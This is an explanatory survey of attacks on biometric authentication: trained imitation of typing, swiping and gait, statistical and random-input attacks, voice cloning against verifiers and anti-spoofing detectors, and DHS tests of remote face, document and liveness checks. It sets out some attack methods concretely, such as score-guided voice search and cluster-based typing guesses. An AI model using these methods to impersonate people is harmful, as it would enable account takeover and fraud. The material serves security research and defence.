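time between releasing two keys = gap between the keys + time spent holding the second key

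If the attacker waits 150 milliseconds between releasing one key and pressing the next, and holds the second key for 90, the two releases are 240 milliseconds apart. Pressure and contact area are also linked, because pressing harder flattens the fingertip against the screen. Khan and colleagues found that attackers could concentrate on six features. Three of these (holding time, pressure and contact area) varied so little from key to key that an attacker could learn them once for each victim.

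Ten attackers each trained on three passwords, put the phone down for 30 seconds, and then tried to type like the victim on another phone. In a second experiment, 30 attackers trained the same way but also received cues during the attempt that showed them where and when to tap.

| | Practice only | Practice and live guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks planned | 30 | 360 |
| Attackers completed the training | 23 | 323 |
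| Of those, succeeded within three attempts | 70% | 97% |
| Share of successes that came at the first attempt | 13% | 81% |

The paper's introduction gives 98% instead of 97%. The success rate for guided attacks was 87% when attackers who never completed the training are included. Eight people took part in both experiments, so they had extra practice before the second. They succeeded in 96% of the attacks for which they had completed the training, about the same as the whole group. This suggests that the extra practice is unlikely to explain the improvement.

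The recordings show that the attackers who failed without guidance could follow the victim's pattern but could not remember it precisely. Between their last two successful practice attempts, the gap between their keystrokes changed by an average of 15 milliseconds and the horizontal position of their taps by 6 pixels. Between the last practice attempt and the first failed attack, the changes were 24 milliseconds and 14 pixels.

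Tey and colleagues would not have seen this problem, because they measured success while attackers were still using the practice program. That was reasonable for their scenario, in which the attacker logs in to a website from their own computer and can keep the program open. Their 99% therefore reflects guided typing more than typing from memory.

Guidance worked less well on more complex passwords, where 68% of attacks succeeded. Making the detector stricter had little effect, as 17 of 20 attacks on one password still succeeded. Attackers did not need a recording of the password itself. When they trained on the victim's typing of "money" and "banker", which together contain all the letter pairs in "monkey", 18 of 20 attacks on "monkey" succeeded.

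Pressure and contact area were harder to collect because phones measure them differently. One phone model reported the same pressure for every touch. An attacker who records a victim on the wrong model may learn nothing useful about pressure, but a detector on a phone that always reports the same pressure could not use it to recognise the owner either.

Imitated swiping seems to carry over from practice to attack better than imitated typing does. The attackers in 2016 also switched phones, and most still succeeded. In a pilot test, a quarter of attacks had failed despite successful training, so the researchers added practice on a task that resembled the real one. A swipe is also easier to remember, because it lasts several hundred milliseconds and the attacker can repeat the same movement, whereas a password requires a sequence of different movements timed to within tens of milliseconds.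 With live guidance, 15 people succeeded in 89 of 90 attacks on Touchalytics.

### Copying a walk

Phones and wearable sensors can recognise people by their gait, the rhythm and movement of their walk. The master's thesis *Gait Mimicking* (2009) contrasts with the typing studies, even though its imitators also had extensive training and feedback. Fifty people enrolled in a system with an equal error rate of 6.2%, and seven of them tried to learn one man's walk. They studied videos, received scores and sometimes walked with him.

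Six of the seven participants reached a plateau, a level of similarity beyond which further effort did not help and often made the imitation worse. One woman reduced the distance between her walk and the victim's from 19.3 to 8.7 in the first session, mainly by changing her posture and arm swing. She then tried to change her hips, feet and upper body, and by the fifth session the distance had risen to 11.4. Another participant found most changes so unnatural that his walk became unstable. The thesis concludes that people learned too little to threaten gait recognition, although an attacker whose plateau fell within the accepted range could still get in.

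*The Plateau*, a later account of the research, explains that people can adopt single details of another person's walk, but that changing several at once tends to make the walk uneven and mechanical. A typist can slow down one keystroke without affecting the next, but a walker who changes the hips also disturbs the shoulders and step length, so correcting one feature can spoil others. Linked features helped the phone imitators because getting one right made others right too, but in walking they hinder an imitator whose body moves differently from the victim's.

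The thesis tested only seven imitators and one victim, so it cannot show that gait is impossible to copy. Attackers can also look for someone who already walks like the victim. Khan and colleagues cite a study of 100 people by Gafurov and others, in which trained imitation failed but choosing the closest match in the database raised the equal error rate to as much as 80%. More recently, researchers recorded 178 different walking patterns from nine people by controlling their speed, step length, step width and thigh lift. They tested these patterns against many gait detectors and concluded that gait is easier to spoof than generally believed.

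Some gait systems analyse video instead of motion-sensor data, and an attacker may not need to learn a new walk to deceive them. *Gait biometrics under spoofing attacks* describes how attackers deceived a system based on silhouettes by dressing like the target and choosing a target of similar build.

### Finding a similar voice

Attackers can use the same approach with voices, by looking for people who already sound like a given speaker. In 2014, Panjwani and Prakash recruited candidates through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. According to Khan and colleagues, the chance of a successful match was only 3%, but the candidates were easier and cheaper to find than professional impressionists.

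A low match rate gives less protection if the attacker can test many people. If each candidate had an independent 3% chance of matching, 23 candidates would give the attacker an even chance of finding at least one match, and 100 would give a 95% chance. The rate measures how often voices happen to be similar enough, and is little evidence of whether someone can learn a voice through practice. An attacker who clones the voice with software doesn't need to search for a similar speaker.

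Two people can also type alike by chance. In the study by Tey and colleagues, one of the 84 attackers passed as her assigned victim more than 80% of the time before any imitation training.

### Newer touch detectors

Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026) report much better resistance to imitation in *BioMoTouch*. Their system combines data from the phone's motion sensors with the pattern of electrical contact a finger makes on the screen, which depends partly on the finger's shape. Eight imitators watched their victims press the screen and then made 100 attempts each. The system accepted about four of the 800 attempts (0.51%).

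An imitator can change how they press but not the shape of their finger, so adding a bodily trait is a plausible defence. The researchers give the imitation rate only for the combined system, so it is unclear how much that trait contributed. The test was also milder than Khan's experiments, in which imitators were trained. Here they learned by watching, and the action they copied was a single press lasting less than a second. *FingerSlid* (2025), which identifies people from vibrations as they slide a finger, likewise defines a mimic as someone who watches the victim and then does their best to copy them. An attacker with recordings of the victim and live guidance would be a harder test for either system.

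### Could an imitator keep it up?

The most successful attacks were short. In 2016 the attacker had to pass one check of eight swipes, and in 2020 the main task was to type one password. Khan and colleagues argued in 2016 that people who can pass one check can pass the next, and their trained attackers did pass several in a row. Khan and colleagues were more cautious about typing in 2020, writing that it was still unclear whether guided attackers could defeat a system that monitors everything the user types.

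Even a skilled imitator would struggle against a phone that locked after one failed check. If they passed each check 90% of the time, and the checks were independent, they would pass ten in a row only 35% of the time. But at the setting used in 2016, the owner passes each check only 80% of the time, and would pass ten in a row 11% of the time. A usable system therefore has to allow some failures, which also helps the imitator. Alternatively, the system could combine evidence from many swipes to detect a small but constant error, such as one in acceleration, though an attacker who only wants to read one message might finish before it had collected enough swipes.

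Laboratory conditions probably helped the attackers in some ways and hindered them in others. They had clear videos or recordings from the same model of phone, and in the 2016 study the victims performed the same tasks that the attackers later would. But most attackers were students or other volunteers who practised for minutes, and a determined criminal could practise for days.

The victims' behaviour was also unusually steady, because the researchers recorded it over a short period in controlled conditions. Halim and colleagues point out that stress, tiredness, posture and illness change how people behave in everyday use. In *Keystroke Biometrics*, Tey, Gupta and colleagues measured some of these effects in 111 people. Background music, exercise and playing games made a typing detector reject genuine users more often, by an average of 3.6 percentage points in one set of results and 5.0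 in another. Loosening the threshold to let these users in would also help imitators.

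## How do machine-made imitations get past biometric checks?

People who imitate a victim have to learn a movement and then repeat it, and many fail at one or the other. Software can reproduce any timing or pitch exactly, so the attacker only has to find values the system will accept. The attacker may have only other people's data to work from, or may have the victim's data from another device, a recording of the victim's voice, or the scores the system returns. Most of these are injection attacks, which bypass the sensor.

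### Inputs that resemble nobody

An attacker can sometimes get past a biometric check without imitating anyone. In *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020) sent biometric systems random numbers in place of measured features.

Random inputs can pass a biometric check even when they are very unlikely to match the owner. Suppose a system measures ten features, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the owner's values always fall in the lower half of the scale. A random input would match the owner on all ten with a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. But a classifier trained to separate the owner from a sample of other people only has to put a boundary somewhere between the two groups. If the boundary runs through the middle of the range of possible inputs, the system accepts half of them, and nearly all of those don't match the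 owner.

Zhao and colleagues call the set of inputs that a system accepts its acceptance region. The false accept rate does not show when this region is too large, because testers measure that rate with other people's data, and data from real people covers only a small part of the range of possible inputs.

The researchers built 16 systems by combining four biometrics (face, voice, gait and swiping) with four types of classifier. In nine of them, random inputs succeeded at a rate higher than the equal error rate. In the worst case, they succeeded 78% of the time against a system with an error rate of 3%, so an attacker would need 1.3 attempts on average. In one voice system with an equal error rate of 3%, random inputs passed as one user 55% of the time.

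These attackers could submit feature values directly. Attackers who can submit only raw data, such as the pixels of an image, have less control over the features, but random raw inputs still passed 12% of the time in a system with an equal error rate of 5%.

To counter this attack, Zhao and colleagues added artificial impostors to the training data, scattered around the owner's samples, so that the classifier had to draw a tighter boundary. Random feature values then succeeded less often than ordinary impostors in 15 of the 16 systems, and accuracy hardly changed. Killourhy and Maxion's password model should be less vulnerable even without this defence, because it rejects anything far from the owner's averages.

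### Typing like everyone else

An attacker facing a tight boundary can still use other people's data, because people resemble one another. This is called a statistical attack. An early one, MasterKey (2011), first submitted the average typing pattern of more than 3,000 people, then varied it in small steps. The first guess worked against 5% to 30% of users, but hundreds more did not get it into most accounts. Fingerprints have a similar weakness. Roy, Memon and Ross reported in 2017 that some partial prints match many people, which affects phones because their small sensors read only part of a finger.

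MasterKey worked poorly against people whose typing was far from the average. In *K-means++ vs. Behavioral Biometrics* (2018), Negi, Sharma and colleagues argued that typists fall into a fairly small number of clusters, so an attacker should try one guess per cluster. In Killourhy and Maxion's data, using more than about ten clusters hardly reduced the distance from the typing samples to their nearest cluster centre.

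The attacker already has the victim's password, perhaps from a data breach, but must also pass a check on how it is typed. The first guess is a random sample of someone else's typing. If it fails, the victim probably types differently, so the attacker's program favours samples far from those it has already tried. It uses a method called K-means++, which picks each sample with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest earlier guess. If three samples lie 1, 2 and 3 units away, their probabilities are 1/14, 4/14 and 9/14.

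Negi and colleagues tested two versions of the attack on Killourhy and Maxion's data and on data from nearly 600 people who each typed five common passwords. In the first, the attacker pays other people to type the victim's password. It got into the accounts of 40% to 70% of users within ten tries. The second is cheaper because it assembles each guess from timings the attacker collected in advance from the general population, and it got into the accounts of 30% to 50%.

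In *Revisiting the Security of Biometric Authentication Systems Against Statistical Attacks*, Habib, Khan and colleagues (2023) chose better guesses by looking for regions where many people's data overlap. A sample from such a region resembles several people at once, and a classifier is least certain there. They attacked systems that recognize people by typing, swiping, mouse movement, gait or voice, and were the first to show that a statistical attack works on voices. The table gives the average share of victims whose accounts the attacks broke into.

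| Attempts allowed | Overlapping regions | Next-best attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 19% |
| 5 | 67% | 49% |
| 10 | 77% | 60% |

If every victim had faced the same 37% risk at each attempt, five attempts would have succeeded against 90% of them. They actually succeeded against 67%, so the attack works quickly on typical people and is much less effective against unusual ones.

An attacker can also carry out a statistical attack through the sensor. In 2013, Serwadda and Phoha programmed a Lego robot to swipe a phone in ways typical of the population. In their later tests, seven swipe detectors were already weak, with false-accept rates between 17% and 32%, and a statistical attack raised those rates to more than 70%.

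### Catching the second guess

Habib and colleagues also built a detector for statistical attacks. A genuine user whom the system rejects by mistake usually tries again in much the same way. A statistical attacker tries something very different, because an efficient search moves far from a failed guess. The detector therefore measures how far two consecutive rejected samples are from each other and from the owner's usual behaviour. It caught 94% of the best attacks and mistook 3% of genuine users' rejected attempts for attacks.

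The 94% excludes victims the attacker impersonated on the first attempt, because the detector needs two rejected samples before it can work. Even a perfect detector would not stop the attacker from impersonating 37% of victims on the first attempt and more on the second. Attackers could also make their second guess resemble the first, though this would slow their search.

Most rejected attempts come from genuine users, so the 3% false-alarm rate also matters. If one in every thousand pairs of rejected attempts came from an attacker, only about 3% of the detector's alarms would be correct. An alarm could reasonably trigger a request for a second form of identification, but it would be a poor reason to lock an account.

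### The victim's data from another device

Phone makers store a user's enrolled biometric data in protected hardware, but the same trait may be easy to record elsewhere. A fitness tracker, for example, measures its wearer's walk. Its data would not directly match the data used by a phone's gait check, because a wrist moves differently from a pocket and many people wear trackers to run. *When Your Fitness Tracker Betrays You* (Eberz, Lovisotto and colleagues, 2018) studied whether an attacker could convert one kind of data into the other.

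The attacker first records other people in both settings and works out how each feature changes from one to the other. The attacker then applies the same change to the victim's data to estimate what the phone would measure. Suppose peak acceleration is usually 1.5 times as high at the wrist as in the pocket. If the tracker recorded 18 for the victim, the attacker would predict 12 for the phone. The prediction is useful only if the ratio is similar for most people. If the ratio varied from 1 to 3, a reading of 18 at the wrist could correspond to anything from 6 to 18 in the pocket.

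Eberz and colleagues recorded 30 people's gait, swiping, mouse movement, eye movement and the heart's electrical activity in two sessions, using different devices and tasks. They then measured how predictable each feature was. Eye, mouse and touchscreen data carried over comparatively well. Gait and heart signals changed much more erratically, although even these included some predictable features, such as the height of the waves in a heartbeat.

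The researchers scored how predictable each feature was rather than how often attacks succeeded, because success also depends on a system's threshold and matching method. Their results therefore show which features an attacker could estimate from data collected elsewhere, but not how often a given phone would accept the estimate. The researchers also assumed that the attacker knows which features the system uses and can inject forged data. A designer could use the same scores to choose features that cannot be predicted this way.

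### Cloned speech and two detectors

The attacker's task is simpler for voices, since a program needs only a recording of someone speaking to clone their voice. In a well-protected system, cloned speech has to pass two detectors. Speaker verification tests whether the voice belongs to the person the caller claims to be, and anti-spoofing tests whether the speech is synthetic. Speaker verification can be highly vulnerable without anti-spoofing (King, 2025, *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*).

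The reason lies in how verification works. A neural network converts each recording into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and learns to give recordings of the same person similar lists. The system then compares the new recording's embedding, a, with the enrolled one, b:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows that the two lists represent. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A good clone scores highly because it sounds like the victim, and the formula does not measure whether a person produced the sound.

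Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, tested both detectors. They cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers, half of them women, with three open-source systems, giving each system 20 minutes of genuine speech per person. They set the verifier's threshold to accept only 0.01% of ordinary impostors.

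| Cloning system | How it works | Average similarity to the speaker | Clones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 | turns text into speech | 0.679 | 82.7% |
| GPT-SoVITS | turns text into speech | 0.598 | 56.2% |
| RVC | converts one person's speech into another's voice | 0.558 | 43.1% |

The verifier accepted clones between 4,000 and 8,000 times as often as ordinary impostors. A higher threshold would not have solved the problem, because genuine recordings of one speaker typically score between 0.6 and 0.8, and many clones scored in or near that range. Although the paper's abstract refers to commercial verification systems, the researchers trained this verifier themselves using a published design, ECAPA-TDNN, so a bank's system might do better or worse.

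The anti-spoofing detector was trained on clones made by the same three systems, and its equal error rate was only 0.83% on speakers who were not in its training data. Hong and colleagues then tested it on 326 clips, 169 of which came from eight newer speech generators that were also absent from the training data. The error rate rose to 24.84%. With so few clips, the true figure could easily be seven points higher or lower, but it would still be many times the original.

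Differences in recording quality may explain part of the increase. Adding background noise to the original test raised the error rate from 0.83% to 16.24%, and training on noisy speech lowered it to 2.55%. Changing the language raised the error rate less. The detector was trained on Mandarin speech, and its error rates on two large English test sets were 3.48% and 4.59%.

Together, the two results give a rough idea of how much protection a second detector adds. If the detectors made independent mistakes, and the anti-spoofing threshold were at the equal error rate, the share of Bert-VITS2 clones that passed both would be

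0.827 × 0.0083 = 0.7%

If the anti-spoofing detector did as badly as it had on the newer generators, the share of imitations that pass both checks would be 0.827 × 0.2484, or about 21%. This assumes the two checks make mistakes independently, which may not be true. A generator that reproduces a voice more faithfully may also leave fewer traces of synthesis, which would raise the share.

### An old detector and a new generator

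Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, tested how an anti-spoofing detector performs without updates. They used AASIST as its developers released it, trained on a 2019 collection of synthetic speech. The voice clones came from Qwen3-TTS, a recent generator that can work from a recording with its transcript or from a speaker embedding alone, and from the older XTTS-v2. Each figure is the percentage of about 100 recordings that the detector flagged as synthetic.

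| Kind of speech | Genuine recordings | Qwen3-TTS, from recording and transcript | Qwen3-TTS, from embedding | XTTS-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read aloud | 19% | 39% | 6% | 86% |
| Meetings | 17% | 13% | 1% | 89% |
| Acted emotion | 14% | 10% | 8% | 91% |
| Air traffic control radio | 99% | 92% | 87% | 91% |

In seven of the eight Qwen3-TTS tests, the detector flagged clones less often than genuine speech. It was useful only for speech read aloud, and only when the generator had worked from both a recording and a transcript. The detector seems to react partly to sound quality. It flagged almost all genuine radio calls, which are noisy and cover a narrow range of frequencies. Genuine meeting recordings also contain background noise that clones lack, which could explain why the clones looked more genuine than the originals.

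How natural a clone sounds to people is a poor guide to whether a detector will catch it. Three people listened to pairs of meeting recordings, one real and one cloned, and had to choose the real one. They wrongly chose the Qwen3-TTS clone 27% to 36% of the time, depending on how the generator had worked, but the XTTS-v2 clone only 6% of the time. They chose the F5-TTS clone in only 1% of pairs, yet the detector caught only 36% of that generator's meeting clips.

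The researchers chose AASIST, a small model from 2022, to represent what someone might download and use, not the best available protection. Their results are evidence about old detectors, but only weak evidence about current ones.

### When the system returns a score

An attacker with no recording of the victim can still find a voice that passes the check if the system reveals a score for how close each attempt came. The attacker submits a voice, notes the score, changes the voice slightly and keeps the changes that raise the score.

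The search is slow if the attacker changes the sound directly, because three seconds of audio can contain 48,000 values and most changes have nothing to do with who is speaking. Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, instead searched among the voices that a speech generator could produce, which requires far fewer values. An ordinary generator helped only a little, because a small change in its settings might barely affect the speaker's apparent identity or might shift it in an unhelpful direction. Hwang and colleagues therefore used a surrogate verifier to train a generator that turns speaker embeddings back into speech. Each change to its settings then shifted the speaker's apparent identity predictably.

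They also tried a shortcut that sends a fixed set of 50 recordings and calculates the victim's embedding from the scores. An example with two-number embeddings shows why this can work. If a recording with the embedding (1, 0) scores 0.6 and another with the embedding (0, 1) scores 0.8, the victim's embedding must be (0.6, 0.8). Real embeddings are much longer, and the surrogate's embeddings only approximate those of the real system, so an estimate from 50 scores may not be close enough.

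The table gives averages over five verifiers, both at the threshold that produces the equal error rate and at a stricter one. The query counts cover only successful attacks.

| Method | Success at the equal error rate | Average queries | Success at the stricter threshold | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the sound directly | 100% | 6,300 | 100% | 13,600 |
| Searching an ordinary generator | 97% | 4,400 | 73% | 11,000 |
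| Searching the specially trained generator | 100% | 300 | 100% | 800 |
| Calculating from 50 scores | 77% | 50 | 35% | 50 |

The paper's headline success rate of 91.65% with 50 queries comes from the most vulnerable verifier at the looser threshold. At the stricter threshold, success with 50 queries ranged from 17% to 60%. All five verifiers were open-source models. Hwang and colleagues asked for permission to test commercial services but did not receive it, and they left liveness checks out of the study. In a small trial, an anti-spoofing detector flagged their generator's speech less often than speech from the ordinary generator, but this evidence is limited because they tested only one detector.

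### Hiding scores and limiting attempts

Hiding the score would remove most of the feedback. Hwang and colleagues list one earlier attack that used only accept-or-reject decisions and needed at least 10,000 queries, although its aims and starting information were different. Removing the score from the screen is not enough because, as they point out, some services show the user only a decision but still send the score to the app.

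Limiting failed attempts would be even more effective. Five attempts are too few for any of the methods in the table to succeed, and 50 failures on one account should be easy to notice. A limit would also sometimes lock out the account's owner. If the system wrongly rejects the owner 20% of the time, and its errors are independent, a limit of five attempts would lock the owner out about three times in 10,000, and a limit of one attempt would do so one time in five.

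Neither measure would do much against attackers who don't need feedback. Someone with a good clone may pass on the first attempt. The statistical attacks of Habib and colleagues don't use scores, and they got into two-thirds of accounts within five attempts.

### How well do detectors recognise new generators?

Anti-spoofing researchers have compared their detectors since 2015 in a series of public challenges called ASVspoof. The latest challenge, described in *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), tests how well detectors handle unfamiliar attacks. Its training, development and evaluation sets contain different speakers and different attacks, with eight attacks in training, eight in development and sixteen in evaluation. The people who made the development and evaluation attacks could also use surrogate detectors to test and improve their voice clones. Some of the evaluation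 attacks filter the clones to mislead either the verifier or the anti-spoofing detector.

The challenge is a fairer test of new attacks than most laboratory experiments, although several of its evaluation attacks are only partly new, adding a filter or a different final stage to a generator from the development set. These attacks were still effective against speaker verification. The organisers' own verifier had an equal error rate of about 5% against human impostors and a much higher one against cloned voices.

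Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) found that many of the detectors entered by 53 teams did well in the final evaluation, but that performance fell on the filtered attacks and on speech compressed by neural networks. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) gives an overall equal error rate of 3.60% for a later detector, but the rate was 0.48% on one attack and 7.74% on another. An attacker who can choose between generators will use the second attack, so the average understates the risk.

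A system that does well against one collection of fakes may not do well against another. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026) describes a system that combines speaker verification with anti-spoofing. Its error score counts rejected owners, accepted strangers and accepted fakes, so lower is better, and accepting everyone would score 1. The system scored 0.04 on the collection it had trained on and 0.40 on another collection, ASVspoof 5.

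Speech generators have also changed since ASVspoof 5. Sharma and Wang (2026), in *VoxENES 2026*, tested eight existing detectors, without retraining them, on English and Spanish speech from ten generators, most of them released in 2025. The best detector had an equal error rate of 29%, and four performed at about chance level or worse. Against one voice converter, Seed-VC, no detector had an equal error rate below 41%. The best detector was trained on ASVspoof 5, but one of the four worst was too, so recent training data was not enough on its own.

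Other results from 2026 are far better. *Teffic-Audio* (2026) describes a fairly simple detector whose developers focused on assembling a broad mix of public training data. Its equal error rate over 14 test sets was 1.45%. In November, *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a company's paper on its own detector, reported an error rate of 0.14% on ASVspoof 5. The best challenge entry's error rate was more than 18 times as high. The company's detector caught at least 99.9% of the fakes from 15 of the 16 attacks, and neither kind of filter defeated it.

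These figures are compatible with those of Sharma and Wang because the tests differ. The challenge entrants had to follow rules about training data, and the generators behind ASVspoof 5 had been public for at least two years by the time of the company's test, so a detector could have learned a great deal about them. The eight detectors in *VoxENES 2026* could not have been trained on the generators of 2025 for nearly as long. King considers unfamiliar generators the hardest problem in the field, and suspects that training on known fakes makes detectors too specific to those fakes. One alternative is to learn mainly what genuine speech is like and treat departures from it as suspect, as the password model does with typing.

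Variety in the training data also matters for detecting machine-made typing. In *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk*, Lotto, Marchiori and Conti (2026) trained detectors to distinguish people from software by keystroke timing alone. Performance on new forgeries depended mainly on whether the training data included forgeries from generators that worked in very different ways. The detector's complexity mattered less, and the most sophisticated forgeries were not always the hardest to catch.

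Testers can measure the risk from any voice generator they can run. *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues, 2026) proposes sampling a large amount of a generator's speech and calculating an upper limit on how often a detector will label the generator's speech genuine. The limit holds with a chosen level of confidence, even if the detector never trained on that generator. The method cannot cover generators that testers can't access.

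Even an accurate error rate can mislead an operator about how a detector will perform in use. An equal error rate is measured at a threshold set for the new recordings, and setting it requires examples already labelled real or fake. *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* (2026) shows what can happen when an operator keeps the old threshold. On a collection of real and fake celebrity recordings, a detector had an equal error rate of 11.2%, which suggests a weakened but usable system. With the threshold from its original data, it rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech. The average of its two error rates was 39.5%, which implies that it accepted only about 0.3% of the fakes.

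## How well do tested face checks stop impostors?

Many banks and government agencies let people open an account remotely by photographing an identity document and taking a selfie. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested products for this purpose in 2025 in its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR) at the Maryland Test Facility. Vendors entered their own products, and DHS published the scores under code names in 2026.

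The rally tested software in three tracks, one for each check that such a system makes: matching a selfie to the photograph on a document, telling genuine documents from counterfeits, and detecting presentation attacks, such as printed photographs, screens and masks. For each measure, DHS set a threshold for acceptable performance and a stricter goal.

A genuine user has to pass all three checks. An impostor may pass two of them without faking anything, so only the remaining check can stop them.

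| What the impostor uses | Why two checks raise no alarm | The check that must stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen ID and their own face | the document is genuine and the person is live | face matching |
| A counterfeit ID with their own photograph | the face matches and the person is live | document validation |
| A stolen ID and a mask of its owner | the document is genuine and the mask resembles its owner | liveness check |

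### Look-alike impostors

Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* describes the matching track, in which 1,632 volunteers used three phone models. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten of the 16 systems met every threshold and five met every goal. Three systems failed to match more than half of genuine users to their own documents.

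To measure the false match rate, testers compare one person's selfie with another person's document. Random pairing produces zero-effort impostors, such as a woman of 25 matched with the document of a man of 70, which few thieves would attempt. For demographically similar pairs, the median system's false match rate was about 11 times higher, and only seven of the 16 systems had acceptable rates. The rally's predecessor gave a similar result. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* reports the testers' rule of thumb that impostors of the same gender and race and a similar age succeed about ten times as often.

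If a system accepts one random impostor in 10,000, an elevenfold increase means it accepts about one similar impostor in 900. A thief who tried 100 stolen IDs at random would have a 1% chance of at least one match, but a thief who chose 100 IDs from people of their own age, sex and ethnicity would have a 10% chance. Limiting the attempts on each account would not prevent this, because every attempt uses a different identity. NIST recommends measuring false matches on pairs of similar age, sex and ethnicity for all face comparisons.

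Even the similar impostors in the rally, whom the testers matched by demographic group, made no effort to pass as their victims. A thief with many stolen IDs could choose the face most like their own. Against gait recognition, choosing the most similar victim worked far better than practicing the victim's walk, and it would probably raise the false match rate for face checks too.

The best products rarely accept look-alikes. Shufti, one of the five vendors that met every goal, reports 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons of similar people, or one in 5,000. According to Mobile ID World, only Paravision kept this rate below one in 10,000.

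A company could also ask employees to review the matches. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, tested this with 801 untrained volunteers and four commercial face-matching algorithms. The pairs of faces came from about nine million comparisons between different people. A threshold that accepts one impostor in 1,000 would let through about 9,000 of those pairs, while one that accepts one in a million would let through about nine. Those nine are the pairs the algorithm scores as most alike, and people tend to find them alike too. Reviewers caught some false matches at every threshold, but they did worse at the stricter ones. Their performance also depended on the algorithm.

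The experiment was harder than ordinary review because the researchers chose the highest-scoring pairs in each range. But it was also easier in one respect, because nine of the 12 pairs that each volunteer judged showed different people. An employee who sees almost only genuine customers may stop expecting an impostor.

### Counterfeit documents

Document validation produced the worst results of the three tracks. The software examined smartphone images of genuine and counterfeit IDs (Singal, 2026, *Inside DHS's RIVR*). The genuine IDs came from Maryland and California, and a Homeland Security laboratory supplied the counterfeits. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven systems accepted too many counterfeits and four rejected too many genuine documents. The table gives three of the results, and some of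 its figures come from Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*.

| System | Genuine documents refused | Counterfeits accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Best overall | 3.15% | 0.88% |
| Fewest genuine documents refused | 0.6% | 13.8% |
| Most genuine documents refused | over 97% | over 10% |

The system in the bottom row performed worse than chance. It accepted fewer than 3% of genuine documents and more than 10% of counterfeits, so a counterfeit was at least three times as likely to be accepted as a genuine document. The sample was narrow, with seven products and documents from two states, but it shows that even a system with a good face matcher may accept a forger who puts their own photo on a counterfeit document.

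### Masks, screens and photographs

Liveness checks are either active or passive. An active check requires the user to do something in real time, such as blink or turn their head, while a passive check analyses an image or video that the system has already taken, with no further action from the user. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* gives the results for six active and 12 passive systems.

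| | Active systems | Passive systems |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 6 | 12 |
| Accepted few enough attacks to meet the threshold | 3 | 1 |
| Refused few enough genuine users to meet the threshold | 2 | 8 |
| Met both thresholds | 1 | 1 |

Most passive systems were easy on genuine users and too easy on attackers. Only two of the 11 that missed the threshold for attacks came close to it. The active systems tended to err the other way. Three of the strongest systems had these error rates:

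| System | Type | Attacks accepted | Genuine users refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | active | 0% | 6% |
| A5 | active | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| P9 | passive | 1.7% | under 0.5% |

A bank with 100,000 genuine applicants would turn away about 6,000 of them with A2 and fewer than 500 with P9. Whether A2's record against attacks justifies rejecting about 5,500 more genuine applicants depends on how many attackers the bank expects and how much each one costs it. A2 also took 18 seconds per user on average.

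A face check with a measured error rate of 0% may still accept some masks or photographs. If it stops all 300 attacks in a test, its true error rate on attacks of the same kind could still be about 1%. If it stops all 1,200 attacks in a larger test, that upper limit falls to about 0.25%.

The published accounts give no figures for the weakest systems in the rally, but results from its predecessor suggest that performance can vary widely. In that test of more than 1,200 presentation attacks, two active and two passive systems stopped every attack, while another had an 88% error rate on printouts and screens, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*.

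The testers sorted attacks into three classes. Facephi, a vendor that took part in the earlier test, describes class A as printed photographs and images on a screen, class B as paper masks and video playback, and class C as sophisticated attacks that need special hardware and a large investment. Expensive attacks are not always harder to detect. The vendor Aware says that its passive system stopped every class C attack in the rally, yet Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports that the same system did not meet the overall threshold for attacks. If both statements are right, the system must have let through too many class A or B attacks.

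### Genuine users in poor light

Tests on laboratory images can understate how often a liveness check refuses genuine users. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial passive systems on photographs of 634 volunteers, taken in September 2024. The vendors had set their systems to refuse 1% of genuine users. Howard and colleagues counted a system as acceptable if it refused fewer than 3% of them on each of three phones.

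| How the volunteers took the photograph | Acceptable systems | Predicted refusals for a typical system |
|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff guiding them | 7 of 9 | 1.4% |
| Good light, with an app guiding them | 4 of 9 | 2.8% |
| Near darkness, with staff guiding them | 1 of 9 | 5.4% |

Results depended on the phone almost as much as on the vendor. One system rejected nobody in office light, but in near darkness it rejected 66% of people using an iPhone 14 and 4% of those using a Galaxy S22.

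The study did not test attacks, but its results matter for security. Nearly everyone who uses such a system is genuine, so its owner hears far more about refused customers than about undetected impostors and may feel pressure to loosen the setting. Howard and colleagues point out that a looser setting can weaken detection even in good light. A change the owner makes for customers in dark rooms can therefore help attackers.

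Refusals also add up across the three checks. If document validation refuses 3.15% of genuine users, the liveness check 4.8% and face matching 1%, and their errors are independent, the share who get through is

0.9685 × 0.952 × 0.99 = 91%

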